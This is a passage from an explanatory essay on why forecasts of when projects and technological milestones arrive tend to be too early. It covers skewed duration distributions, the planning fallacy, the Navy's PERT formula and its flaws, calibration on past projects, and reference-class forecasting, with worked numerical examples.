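# Correcting Optimism in Timeline Forecasts of Technological Milestones

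## What makes a timeline forecast optimistic

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when people will finish or first achieve something, such as a building, a piece of software, a cure or a machine with a new ability. In 1969 the mayor of Montreal, Jean Drapeau, announced that the stadium for the city's 1976 Olympics would have a retractable roof, the first on any stadium. The roof was in place in 1989, twenty years after the announcement instead of seven. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) describes this case and that of British Columbia, which joined Canada in 1871 on the promise of a railway to the west coast by 1881 and got it in 1885.

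Planners correct such errors with two kinds of method. Three-point estimation combines an optimistic, a likely and a pessimistic guess, and reference-class forecasting starts from how long similar things took. Both were developed for projects with a plan, a budget and a probable end. It is less clear that they suit forecasts of inventions such as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at almost all cognitive work). Whether they do depends largely on why those forecasts go wrong.

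A timeline forecast is optimistic if it gives a date earlier than the milestone's actual arrival, whether or not anyone welcomes the milestone. Someone who dreads a new weapon and expects it in 2030 has made an optimistic forecast if it appears in 2040. One late arrival is weak evidence that the forecaster is biased, because someone who always correctly identifies the date by which a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving will still be too early half the time. To detect bias, one needs many forecasts and must know which kind of date the forecaster meant to give.

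### Mode, median, mean and quantile

Project durations are skewed because they can't fall below zero but have almost no upper limit. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) add in *Time Predictions* that a delayed project can be delayed further, while a quick one has little time left to save. They have not seen a five-year project finish in two weeks. Their example of a striking success is T-REX, an infrastructure project in Denver that finished 22 months ahead of a schedule of about seven years.

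A common model for such durations is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a normal bell curve. For a project with a median of 4 years and a log-standard deviation (σ) of 1, moving one standard deviation from the median multiplies or divides the duration by *e* (about 2.72), so roughly two thirds of such projects would take between 1.5 and 10.9 years. "The" duration of a project could mean any of several numbers. The mode is the most likely duration, where the distribution peaks. The median is the duration that the project is as likely to exceed as not. The mean is the average over many repetitions. A quantile is the duration that a stated share of cases does not exceed, so the project has an 80% chance of taking no longer than its P80, and P50 is the median.

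| Value | Formula (median *m*) | Years if *m* = 4, σ = 1 | Chance of finishing by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | *m* · e^(−σ²) | 1.5 | 16% |
| Median (P50) | *m* | 4.0 | 50% |
| Mean | *m* · e^(σ²/2) | 6.6 | 69% |
| P80 | *m* · e^(0.84σ) | 9.3 | 80% |
| P95 | *m* · e^(1.645σ) | 20.7 | 95% |

Suppose a planner knows this distribution perfectly and a client asks for the most likely duration. The planner correctly answers a year and a half. The work takes longer than that 84% of the time, and half the time it takes more than 2.7 times as long. The optimism comes entirely from treating the mode as the completion date, not from wishful thinking or a mistake about the project.

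The gap between the mode and the mean widens quickly as uncertainty grows. With a median of 4 years and σ at 0.5, the mode is 3.1 years and the mean 4.5. With the same median and σ at 2, the mode is under a month and the mean almost 30 years. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) applied a skewed model of this kind to software tasks and advised planners to look for the most uncertain tasks, since those dominate the mean time to completion.

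People seldom say what kind of estimate they are giving, and many do not know. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which software developers estimated a programming task and then explained what their estimate meant. Of the developers, 37% meant the effort needed if nothing went wrong, 27% meant the most likely effort, 9% meant a safe figure, and only 5% meant the median. The other 22% could not say. If an organisation assumes that all these estimates have an even chance of being met, its developers will seem optimistic, partly because it has misunderstood what they meant.

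Adding up most-likely figures makes a forecast more optimistic, because only means add up properly. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of a commute whose most likely length is 30 minutes and whose mean is 40. Two hundred trips take about 8,000 minutes, but the most-likely figures add up to 6,000. They also describe an IT project of 443 tasks, of which 215 took fewer hours than estimated and 196 took more. The project still took 15% more hours than the sum of the estimates, because the overruns were much larger than the savings.

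### Measuring how early a forecast was

The lead-time ratio is the actual time from forecast to milestone divided by the forecast time. A ratio above 1 means the forecast date was too early, and a ratio below 1 means it was too late. The ratio was 20/7, or 2.9, for Drapeau's roof, 1.4 for the Canadian railway, and about 0.74 for T-REX. Until a milestone arrives, we can only put a lower bound on its ratio. In 1985, for example, the lower bound for the roof was 2.3.

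The size of the bias depends on whether one uses the mean or the median ratio. *The Hidden Biases in Production Planning*, an article from the Project Production Institute, reports schedule data for 437 pipeline projects, with a mean overrun of 17% and a median overrun of 0%. Measured from the start of each project, those are lead-time ratios of 1.17 and 1.00. The planners were unbiased by the median but clearly optimistic by the mean, because the late projects missed their dates by more than the early ones did, and three pipelines with very long delays raised the average. An engineer who wants an even chance of finishing one pipeline on time can leave the schedule alone, but a company that pays crews by the day on forty pipelines should allow about 17% more time. The gap between the mean and the median can be much wider. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a study of 4,000 software projects with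 a median overrun of around 0% and a mean of 107%.

Averaging the ratios of actual to forecast time can make forecasts look optimistic even when their errors balance out. A forecast half as long as the actual time has a ratio of 2, and one twice as long has a ratio of 0.5. These errors are proportionally equal and in opposite directions, but the ratios average 1.25 rather than 1. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting back gives exactly 1.

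### The planning fallacy

People also misjudge how long their work will take, though none of this arithmetic depends on that. The best-known pattern is the planning fallacy, named by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even when they have plenty of experience of missing their own schedules. The planning fallacy means underestimating one's own task while knowing that similar tasks ran late. Someone who guesses too low without having done anything similar lacks that knowledge, so the term doesn't apply.

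Buehler and colleagues tested the idea on 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were in the last semester of their honours thesis. Each student predicted three submission dates: a best guess, the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when the theses came in. The average best guess was 33.9 days, the best case 27.4 and the worst case 48.6, but the students took 55.5 days on average. Only 29.7% finished by their best guess, and 48.7% by their worst-case date.

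The true delay was even larger, because the averages leave out four students who had not submitted when the record-keeping stopped two semesters later. These are censored cases, meaning that only a minimum duration is known. Still, students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between prediction and outcome, so a forecaster can be badly biased and still rank projects well.

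The students seem to have believed their predictions, rather than stating hopes while privately expecting worse. Buehler and colleagues tested this with everyday tasks. Students said they were 74% certain, on average, of finishing a school project by their predicted time, but they finished only 37% of the projects by then. Telling some of them beforehand that the researchers would compare predictions with outcomes made no difference. When another group thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, 7% concerned past experience and 3% concerned possible problems.

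Kahneman and Tversky attributed the fallacy to this habit of attention, which they called the internal approach and contrasted with an external approach. The terms "inside view" and "outside view" are Kahneman's and Dan Lovallo's, and their *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) traces overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view. A forecaster taking the inside view goes through the steps of the plan and adds up the time they should need, so the forecast leaves out anything the plan omits. A forecaster taking the outside view starts from how long similar tasks have usually taken, which requires no theory of how this particular plan might fail.

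Even a careful planner who forecasts from the details of a project can be too optimistic, because many small risks add up. Kahneman and Tversky mention late materials, strikes and bad weather on a building site. If there are ten such hazards, each independent and each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%. A planner who considers them one at a time can reasonably dismiss each one and still underestimate the chance of a delay.

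The planning fallacy is less general than its fame suggests. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed the research on time predictions and found no overall tendency towards optimism. Short laboratory tasks and small software jobs showed none, while software projects of at least 100 work hours had a median overrun of about 20%. *Planning for the planning fallacy* (Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck, 2012) examined about 4,000 public and private projects from two sources. In one dataset practically every project went over budget, while the other showed little or no sign of the fallacy in either cost or duration. If everyone shared the bias, it should have appeared in both datasets.

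### Causes that call for different remedies

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) sorts the reasons for bad forecasts into delusion, deception and bad luck. A fourth reason is selection in which forecasts people act on and record. All four produce late projects, but a remedy for one can be useless against another.

The natural remedy for wishful or narrow thinking is to look at past cases, but recalling them is not enough. Buehler and colleagues gave students a computer assignment and had some of them first recall when they usually finished such work. Their predictions were still too early by 1.0 day on average, against 1.3 days in the control group. Students who also had to describe how their usual pattern might repeat itself this time made predictions that were too early by only 0.1 day on average. But these predictions were no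 more accurate. Their typical error, ignoring direction, was about as large as before (1.9 days against 1.8), because some were now too late by as much as others were too early.

Better statistics do little to correct a forecast that its promoter already knows is too low. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the first budget of the Sydney Opera House, seven million Australian dollars, as a political number meant to win approval before an election. The architect's son told Flyvbjerg that it was an eighth of the real budget. The building opened ten years late and cost 102 million. Urban rail projects often compete for money from a fund, while road money tends to come as block grants, and the forecasts differ accordingly. In a study of 234 projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a stated main cause of wrong traffic forecasts for a quarter of the rail projects and none of the roads. The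 remedies for deliberate optimism are penalties, outside review and making promoters pay part of the overrun. Adding a percentage to the estimate, known as an uplift, may lead promoters to submit a lower one.

Selection can make a set of forecasts optimistic even when no single forecaster is. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out that people start the projects that look quick and drop those that look slow, so the estimates that can be compared with an outcome are disproportionately the low ones. Competitive bidding has the same effect. If five honest firms make estimates that scatter around the truth with a log-standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest will typically be about 30% too low, and the lowest bid usually wins. The client should correct for the number of bidders. Training the firms to be less optimistic would be a mistake, because they are not optimistic. Anyone who studies forecasts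 should also collect those for abandoned and rejected projects.

Some forecasts are optimistic because they leave no room for obstacles that nobody could have named in advance. In Seattle, the tunnel-boring machine Bertha broke down after four months and a thousand feet of digging because of damage from a steel pipe, and the highway project finished four years late. No planner could have been expected to list that pipe. Flyvbjerg and colleagues are wary of this explanation because managers like it. It excuses a single miss, but if projects of a certain kind regularly meet surprises, the forecast should include them as a longer tail, even though the plan cannot list any of them. Forecasters can allow for them with a wider range and spare time. How much is hard to say when the tail follows a power law, because a few extreme cases then dominate every average.

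### A team's plan and an outsider's forecast

Most of this evidence is about people forecasting work that they will do themselves or pay others to do, not breakthroughs that anyone might make. A team can work faster or reduce the scope of a project to fit the date. The Sydney Opera House that opened in 1973 was a scaled-down version. Students with a deadline finished close to it, whatever they had predicted. Someone forecasting a breakthrough by others can't speed up the work or reduce its scope, often can't list the remaining steps, and has to allow for the possibility that the breakthrough never comes.

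Outsiders may not err in the same direction as the people doing the work. Buehler and colleagues gave other students details about the people doing a computer assignment, including each person's own prediction, and asked when the work would be done. The people doing it predicted 5.5 days and the observers predicted 8.5, but it took 6.8, so the observers' error was larger and in the opposite direction. We therefore can't conclude that forecasters predict breakthroughs too early just because students finish their theses later than they expect. The experiment hardly proves that outsiders are pessimistic about technology, though, because the observers knew the assignment's deadline and forecasters of inventions have no deadline to go by.

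Kahneman and Tversky cited the date of an effective cure for leukemia as a question with little or no relevant record to consult. For new products, they suggested comparing the percentage by which development costs exceed the budget. This is easier to compare across technologies than the costs themselves, because the causes of unrealistic planning are much the same everywhere. The lead-time ratio allows a similar comparison for dates. The time needed to find a cure is hard to compare with the time needed to build a tunnel, but forecasts of both can be too early by the same factor, and a forecaster can check past forecasts of inventions for this error.

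## Three-point estimates and the PERT formula

The best-known method for combining three estimates into one forecast comes from the US Navy's programme to build Polaris, a submarine-launched ballistic missile. In January 1958 the Navy Special Projects Office, which ran the programme, formed a team with staff from Lockheed and the consultancy Booz, Allen & Hamilton. The team called its method PERT, which now usually stands for Program Evaluation and Review Technique. The office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) describes the method, and *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom, Clark and Fazar, 1959) presented it to a wider readership.

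Until then the office had tracked Polaris on charts that rated each subsystem as in "good shape" or having a "minor weakness". A small milestone could slip without anyone noticing that a large one depended on it. The PERT team instead drew the programme as a network, with a circle for each event and an arrow for each activity from one event to the next. They thought the network might need more than 5,000 events. Engineers estimated how long each activity would take, and a computer added up the times along every path through the network. The longest path is called the critical path because a delay to anything on it delays the whole project.

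The team knew that a research programme has few precedents to base a schedule on, so they relied on the judgement of the people doing the work. PERT is therefore an inside-view method, though it gives a range for each step of the plan.

Planners still use the PERT formula. Smith (2026), in *Approaches for estimating activity durations and probabilities*, lists it among three widely used three-point techniques, along with a plain average of the three values. Ortiz and Schwarz, in *Evaluation of mean and variance approximations in three point estimation*, surveyed 52 professionals at a project managers' meeting in Uruguay in 2014. Fifty relied on expert judgement, and 17 of those combined it with three-point estimates.

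### From three answers to a mean

An interviewer asked the engineer for three durations. The "likely" time was the mode, though the interviewer could also describe it as the "time you would expect", which sounds more like a mean. The optimistic time was one that the engineer had practically no hope of beating. The pessimistic time was harder to define, and the team settled on a duration that one in a hundred similar activities might need.

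Call the three answers *a* (optimistic), *m* (most likely) and *b* (pessimistic). The team assumed that the duration *t* follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between two fixed end points that can lean to either side. Its height at *t* is proportional to

(*t* − *a*)^α · (*b* − *t*)^γ

where α and γ set the shape. The algebra is easier on a scale from 0 to 1, so let *x* = (*t* − *a*)/(*b* − *a*), and let *r* be the position of the most likely value on that scale. Then

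- mode of *x*: *r* = α/(α + γ)
- mean of *x*: (α + 1)/(α + γ + 2)
- variance of *x*: (α + 1)(γ + 1)/[(α + γ + 2)²(α + γ + 3)]

The three answers don't fully determine the curve. If α and γ both double, the peak narrows but doesn't move, and the mean shifts closer to it. The team therefore assumed that the standard deviation is one sixth of the range, (*b* − *a*)/6, a rule of thumb for curves with a single peak. (On a normal curve, a range of six standard deviations centred on the mean contains 99.7% of cases.) On the 0-to-1 scale the variance is then 1/36, which together with *r* fixes α and γ.

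Finding them requires solving a cubic equation for every activity, which was demanding for the computers of 1958. The team solved it for five values of *r* and noticed that the mean rises almost linearly with *r*.

| Position of the mode (*r*) | Exact mean of *x* | Approximation (4*r* + 1)/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.205 | 0.167 |
| 1/8 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| 1/4 | 0.323 | 0.333 |
| 3/8 | 0.408 | 0.417 |
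| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Converting the straight line back into months or years gives the PERT formula:

mean = *a* + (*b* − *a*)(4*r* + 1)/6 = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6

The 4 can also be explained by the mean of a beta distribution, which is (*a* + (α + γ)*m* + *b*)/(α + γ + 2). The PERT formula for the mean is therefore exact when α + γ = 4, as eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Advanced Scheduling Techniques* points out. But the standard deviation is then exactly one sixth of the range only if the mode lies about 15% of the way in from one end. The formulas for the mean and standard deviation can also both be exact if the mode is in the middle of the range, because the mean of a symmetrical distribution is always at its centre. For any other mode, at least one of them is an approximation, even if the duration follows a beta distribution.

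The team admitted that, lacking data, they had chosen the beta distribution by "intuition". The formula places the mean a third of the way from the most likely value to the midpoint of the range, and they wondered whether a quarter, a half or a tenth would be better. They made the fraction adjustable in the computer program and planned to revise it as Polaris produced actual times. So many analysts asked about the distribution that Clark published a letter to explain it, *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time* (1962). According to Ortiz and Schwarz, the justification for the beta was convenience.

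Suppose an engineer gives 2, 4 and 12 months for a task. The PERT mean is (2 + 16 + 12)/6 = 5 months, and the standard deviation is 10/6, or about 1.7 months. (Solving the cubic gives a mean of 4.9 months, so the linear formula is close here.) If nine such tasks follow one another, the most likely values add up to 36 months and the PERT means to 45. Adding the means improves on adding the most likely values, and it needs no data beyond the three estimates.

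### What "pessimistic" means

The formula treats *a* and *b* as absolute limits, but real durations have no upper limit, so the planner has to use an extreme value instead. The Navy team chose the worst case in a hundred. eCampusOntario describes a common practice of using P95, the worst case in twenty, for the pessimistic time and P5 for the optimistic time.

The choice matters a great deal when durations are strongly skewed. For example, the lognormal project in the previous section has a median of 4 years, a log-standard deviation of 1, and a mode of 1.5 years. We can suppose the planner knows the mode and every quantile exactly.

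| End points given to PERT | PERT mean (years) | PERT standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| P10 and P90 (1.1 and 14.4) | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| P5 and P95 (0.8 and 20.7) | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| P1 and P99 (0.4 and 41.0) | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| True values | 6.6 | 8.6 |

An honest, perfectly informed planner can thus report a mean 31% too low or 19% too high, depending on a convention that may not appear in the schedule. With P10 and P90, the reported mean is below the median. The reported standard deviation is too small in every case, so the schedule looks more certain than it is even when the mean is too high.

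The Navy's definition of the pessimistic time also excluded some of the worst outcomes as "acts of God", including wrecks, unusual strikes and some research failures. If every expert expected a research project to succeed and it failed, the failure counted as an act of God and the engineer did not have to allow for it. If the experts disagreed, the pessimistic time had to cover a failure and a fresh start. The Navy Special Projects Office mentioned an alternative that deserved "serious consideration", which was to ask for a time assuming success and, separately, for the probability of success. That would suit an uncertain invention much better than a single pessimistic date, which cannot represent the possibility that the invention never succeeds.

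### When everything has to be ready

A project often has to wait for several activities that run in parallel. Suppose ten teams each have an independent 90% chance of finishing by 1 June, and assembly can't begin until all ten have finished. The chance that assembly can begin on time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To raise that chance to 90%, each team would need about a 99% chance of finishing by 1 June.

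This effect is called merge bias because it arises where paths merge. PERT doesn't account for it, because it calculates the average length of each path and takes the longest. The project's true average length is the average of whichever path turns out longest, which is never less than PERT's figure and is usually more. The Navy team gave the example of two parallel activities that each take 12 months on average, with a standard deviation of one month. Waiting for both takes about 12.5 months on average. With ten such activities, the wait would be about 13.5 months, but PERT would still give 12. The team guessed that their shortcut made the forecast for Polaris as a whole a couple of months too early.

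Roos and den Hertog (2021) proved in *A distributionally robust analysis of the program evaluation and review technique* that, if activities are independent, PERT's figure is the lowest expected duration possible for any distributions with the given ranges and means, so its error can only be an underestimate. The error was small in a standard set of test projects, where the highest possible expected duration was on average less than 1% above PERT's, and always less than 3% above it. But they let activities deviate by no more than 15%. In the example of 2, 4 and 12 months, the pessimistic time is three times the most likely one, so these results are reassuring for routine work with narrow ranges but not for research.

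The bias reverses when any one of several activities would be enough. If ten teams try different routes to the same result and each has an independent 10% chance of success by a certain date, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. The Navy team noted that their model would then have to use the shortest time instead of the longest. Before adjusting a technology forecast for merge bias, a forecaster should check whether the milestone needs all of its listed components or only one of several alternatives.

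### Errors that tasks share

PERT also assumes that errors in different tasks are independent, so in a long schedule the late tasks and early tasks largely cancel out. Suppose 100 tasks follow one another, each taking one week on average with a standard deviation of one week. The total averages 100 weeks, but its standard deviation is only 10 weeks, because the variances of independent tasks add up to 100 and the standard deviation is the square root of that sum. A planner would conclude that the project has a 90% chance of finishing within 113 weeks.

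In practice the same people, budget and management affect all the tasks, and often the same person estimated them. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, represent this by multiplying every task time in a project by the same unknown factor. If that factor averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the total still averages 100 weeks, but its standard deviation rises from 10 to about 32, and adding tasks would hardly reduce it as a share of the total. If the total is roughly lognormal, the 90% date moves from week 113 to about week 142, and the chance of finishing after week 113 rises from 10% to 29%.

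Dividing a plan into finer steps gives a false sense of precision. If forecasters assume the errors are independent, each division makes the total look more certain, but it doesn't reduce an error that all the steps share. Trietsch and Baker call this the most harmful result of the independence assumption, because the safety margin in a large project shrinks almost to nothing as a share of the schedule.

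### PERT against records of real projects

Trietsch and Baker found no evidence that anyone had successfully tested PERT's calculation on field data. They draw on records that Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues (2012) analysed in *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core* to see which distribution fits the ratio of actual to estimated times. A lognormal was statistically plausible in every test, though sometimes only after a correction for hidden earliness. Workers who finish early often report finishing exactly on time, so too many tasks have a recorded ratio of exactly 1. In the data from one residential construction project, a formal test rejected the lognormal because of this cluster. After the researchers corrected for it and for rounding, the lognormal fitted easily.

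The spread in the field data was far wider than PERT allows for. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, ranged from about 0.37 to above 2, with a median of about 1. Trietsch and Baker say that PERT's beta calculation gives a good approximation only up to 0.66, and 80% of the cases exceeded that limit.

The formulas make this hard to avoid. The PERT standard deviation divided by the PERT mean is (*b* − *a*)/(*a* + 4*m* + *b*), which can't exceed 1 and reaches 1 only if the optimistic and most likely times are both zero. In the example of 2, 4 and 12 months it is 0.33, a narrower spread than in any of the field data, even though the pessimistic time is six times as long as the optimistic one.

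Trietsch and Baker then tested whole projects from two families, one of nine projects and one of five, each with a single organisation and manager. For each project, they added up the estimated times of all activities, as if the activities had run one after another, and calculated the probability under PERT's assumptions of a total no longer than the actual one. If the assumptions were right, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

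In the nine-project family, outcomes clustered at the top of PERT's forecast distributions, and eight of the nine projects finished after the date PERT gave them a 90% chance of meeting. The probability of so uneven a result by chance was below 1 in 2,000. The independence assumption contributed to the error, but the main cause was that the estimates were consistently too low, so even a perfect formula for combining them would have produced dates that were too early.

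The estimates for the five-project family were only moderately optimistic. The main error was assuming that the tasks' deviations would cancel out, when each project had run fast or slow as a whole. The family's probabilities were 0.0009, 0.0071, 0.39, 0.83 and 0.997, so three of the five projects fell in the most extreme 2% of outcomes, two of them surprisingly short and one surprisingly long. If PERT were right, that would happen in about one in 13,000 such families.

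The sample is small, and Trietsch and Baker were promoting a replacement for PERT, although they tested PERT with a lognormal distribution instead of the beta, which could only improve its results. The test also used a single estimate for each activity, so it doesn't show what pessimistic times engineers would have given if asked.

### Does naming a pessimistic case help?

Three-point estimation could reduce optimism because the formula gives the pessimistic case some weight, and because imagining what could go wrong might make the forecaster more cautious.

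The PERT formula corrects little when the worst-case estimate is itself too optimistic, as it was for the thesis students studied by Buehler and colleagues. Combining their average best case, best guess and worst case gives 35.3 days, only 1.4 days longer than the best guess, which was 21.6 days too short. With PERT's standard deviation of 3.5 days, the actual average would have seemed almost impossible.

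Imagining trouble seems to do little to improve people's forecasts of their own work. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, asked 81 students to pick an assignment due within three weeks and write a scenario for completing it. Some described the best case, some the worst case and some a realistic case. They then gave the date they would finish if events matched the scenario, followed by the date they really expected to finish.

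Students who wrote worst-case scenarios listed nearly six problems on average, while those who wrote realistic ones listed one problem for every two scenarios. In the worst-case scenarios, the students finished 0.7 days after the deadline, but when asked what they really expected, they predicted finishing 1.4 days before it. The best-case group predicted finishing 1.5 days before the deadline and the realistic group 1.1 days before, and the differences between the groups were too small to be meaningful. On average the students finished almost exactly at the deadline. Two thirds finished later than they had predicted, and a fifth missed the deadline, though none had expected to.

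The students may have ignored their worst cases because these were far-fetched, and they had rated them as less plausible. Newby-Clark and colleagues therefore asked 107 other students for three scenarios in turn, requiring only that each differ from the earlier ones. The later scenarios were milder than the worst cases in the first experiment. Among the students whose finishing times the researchers could obtain, the third scenario implied finishing an average of 0.9 days before the deadline, very close to the actual average of 1.0. But the students' final predictions followed the first scenario instead, averaging 1.8 days before the deadline.

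In a third experiment, with 99 students, some wrote the best case first, others wrote the worst case first, and a control group wrote neither. Again the groups' final predictions did not differ reliably, and they were about a day too early on average. In a fourth experiment, students wrote about completing their tax returns. Plausible optimistic scenarios influenced predictions more than implausible ones did, but plausible pessimistic scenarios had no more influence than implausible ones.

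People did take pessimistic scenarios into account when they predicted someone else's finishing time, which suggests that they ignore such scenarios for their own work more from wishful thinking than from a lack of imagination. The experiments may therefore not apply to people who forecast other people's inventions, since they may well respond to a pessimistic scenario. For a team that plans its own work, the results suggest asking someone outside the team for the pessimistic time. All these tasks were short and had deadlines, though, so the experiments are weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a project of several years.

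Many people also give ranges that are too narrow. Trietsch and Baker cite a 1974 review by Tversky and Kahneman in which ranges that should have contained the answer 98% of the time contained it about 70% of the time. Suppose the planner of the 4-year lognormal project is overconfident in this way, equally at both ends. The planner's P1 and P99 are then really P15 and P85, or 1.4 and 11.3 years. With these values, PERT gives a mean of 3.1 years, less than half the true mean of 6.6, even though the planner's most likely value is exactly right. Equal overconfidence at both ends produces optimism when the distribution is skewed this way, because cutting off the long upper tail removes far more time than cutting off the short lower one.

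### Repairs

MacCrimmon and Ryavec, in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964), separated three sources of error in the estimate for a single activity: the choice of the beta distribution, the formulas for its mean and standard deviation, and the imprecise answers people give. Much of the later work concerns the distribution and the formulas.

The simplest way to improve the formulas is to ask for quantiles that people can understand and weight them accordingly. Perry and Greig proposed such formulas in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Subjective Distributions in PERT* (1975), arguing that nobody had a prior reason to expect a beta distribution. A well-known rule from the statisticians Egon Pearson and John Tukey gives the median a weight of 0.63 and P5 and P95 0.185 each. For the 4-year lognormal, this rule gives 6.5 years, almost exactly the true mean, whereas PERT's weights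 gave 4.6 years from the same P5 and P95. Keefer and Verdini reported in *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters* (1993) that approximations of this type were several orders of magnitude more accurate than PERT's for beta distributions.

That result assumes accurate inputs. If an overconfident planner gives P15 and P85 believing they are P5 and P95, the Pearson–Tukey rule yields 4.9 years for the same project, which is a quarter too low. This is still better than PERT, so anyone who collects three-point answers, including those who survey AI researchers, would do better to ask for a median and two stated quantiles. The remaining error comes entirely from the planner's judgment, and we can't detect it by changing the weights.

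Changing the shape of the distribution achieves less. In 2008, Hahn proposed mixing the beta with a uniform distribution, in which every duration between *a* and *b* is equally likely. Ortiz and Schwarz explain that an expert using PERT can't otherwise express more uncertainty without widening the range. For the task with estimates of 2, 4 and 12 months, an equal mix raises the mean from 5 months to 6 and the standard deviation from 1.7 to 2.6. The chance of needing more than 12 months is still zero, so the mixture doesn't help if the pessimistic time is too short, and it can't replace a heavy-tailed distribution. Ortiz and Schwarz cite a 2014 finding by Hajdu and Bokor that the choice of distribution affected a project's completion time less than a 10% error in the three estimates did.

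Simulation accounts for merge bias. A computer draws a random duration for every activity, finds the longest path, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of finishing dates for the whole network. This required too much computing power when PERT was new but is practical today. *PERT Completion Times Revisited* used simulation to show how inaccurate PERT's estimates can be in simple textbook examples, and questioned whether they are useful even as approximations. But any errors in the planner's inputs carry through to the simulation's results. According to Trietsch and Baker, the usual risk-analysis software treats risks as independent unless the user enters correlations, and users have no established way to estimate them.

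Calibration on past estimates is the only one of these repairs that addresses biased inputs directly. Trietsch and Baker's method needs only one estimate per task. For every finished project, the planner divides each task's actual time by its estimate and takes the logarithm of each ratio. The average of these logarithms measures the project's overall overrun, and their standard deviation measures how much the overrun varied among tasks. To forecast a new project, the computer picks a past project at random, applies its overrun and variation to all the new estimates, adds up the times, and repeats. Because all the tasks in a run share one project's overrun, they run late together, as they do in reality.

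Suppose a firm's tasks have typically taken 1.4 times their estimates, with a coefficient of variation of 1. A task estimated at 5 months then has a median duration of 7 months, a mean of about 10 and a P80 of about 14. For the same task, PERT with estimates of 2, 4 and 12 months gives a mean of 5 and a P80 of about 6.4. Trietsch and Baker forecast each of the nine projects from the other eight, and eight of the nine would have finished by the date given a nominal 90% chance.

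An organisation has to derive the correction from its own record, because biases differ. One set of software estimates that Trietsch and Baker discuss had very little average bias but varied widely, so a uniform allowance for optimism would have made those forecasts worse. Critical chain scheduling, a popular alternative to PERT, makes the opposite correction. Its users assume that people pad their estimates, so they halve the original estimates and then add half of the time they removed as a shared buffer. Trietsch and Baker found no pessimistic bias in any of their field data and concluded that the method would have failed in every case.

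The Navy team planned from the start to compare estimates with actual times, but half a century later Trietsch and Baker found that PERT was still uncalibrated in practice. If an organisation has no history of its own, they suggest using data from its industry, which gives a wider range. Forecasting inventions is harder still, because forecasters have few finished tasks to learn from and often no list of the tasks that remain.

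## Reference-class forecasting and its track record

Reference-class forecasting compares a whole project with earlier projects of the same kind. It therefore doesn't need a list of tasks, whereas Trietsch and Baker's method of calibrating task estimates on past projects does. Kahneman and Tversky described the idea in *Intuitive Prediction*, which appeared as a technical report in 1977 and as a journal article in 1979. Governments began using it about 25 years later. Most of the evidence on its accuracy concerns costs rather than dates.

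### The curriculum team

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a team of academics and teachers, including Kahneman, who were writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long similar teams had needed from a similar stage. The expert answered that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten more years. The expert also thought the present team was slightly below average in resources and potential. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

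The lead-time ratio was 3.2 for the longest estimate and 5.3 for the shortest. The expert knew the relevant record but did not use it when writing the slip. The better forecast came from one person's memory of a few teams, without written data, so the story illustrates reference-class forecasting but hardly tests it.

The expert's answer also included a 40% failure rate, which a range of seven to ten years leaves out. If the successful teams' finishing times were spread evenly over those three years, a new team would have a 50% chance of finishing within 9.5 years, because 50 of every 100 teams would be done by then. Its chance of finishing would never reach 80% by any date, because only 60 of every 100 teams ever finish.

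### Moving a guess towards the class average

Flyvbjerg divides the method into three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be comparable to the new project, builds a distribution of their outcomes, and decides where the new project falls in it.

For this last decision, Kahneman and Tversky proposed moving the forecaster's own guess towards the class average, and moving it further the worse such guesses predict. Let *A* be the average outcome in the class, *G* the guess, and ρ the correlation between guesses and outcomes in past cases. If guesses vary about as much as outcomes do, then

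forecast = *A* + ρ · (*G* − *A*)

The forecast ranges from the class average *A*, when past guesses were uncorrelated with outcomes (ρ = 0), to the original guess *G*, when past guesses were perfect (ρ = 1). For the curriculum team, *A* is about 8.5 years, excluding teams that gave up, and *G* is about 2. The forecast is 5.3 years if ρ is 0.5 and 7.9 years if ρ is 0.1. Forecasters should also widen their range towards the spread of outcomes in the class.

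The formula corrects for unreliable guesses but relies on their being right on average, and optimistic guesses are too short on average. In a study by Buehler and colleagues, students predicted that they would finish their theses in 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. For a student who made the average prediction, the formula gives 55.5 + 0.77 × (33.9 − 55.5), or 38.9 days, which is still 16.6 days too short. A separate correction for the average error could multiply every prediction by 55.5/33.9, or 1.64. Planners now do essentially this under the name of reference-class forecasting.

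### The British uplift

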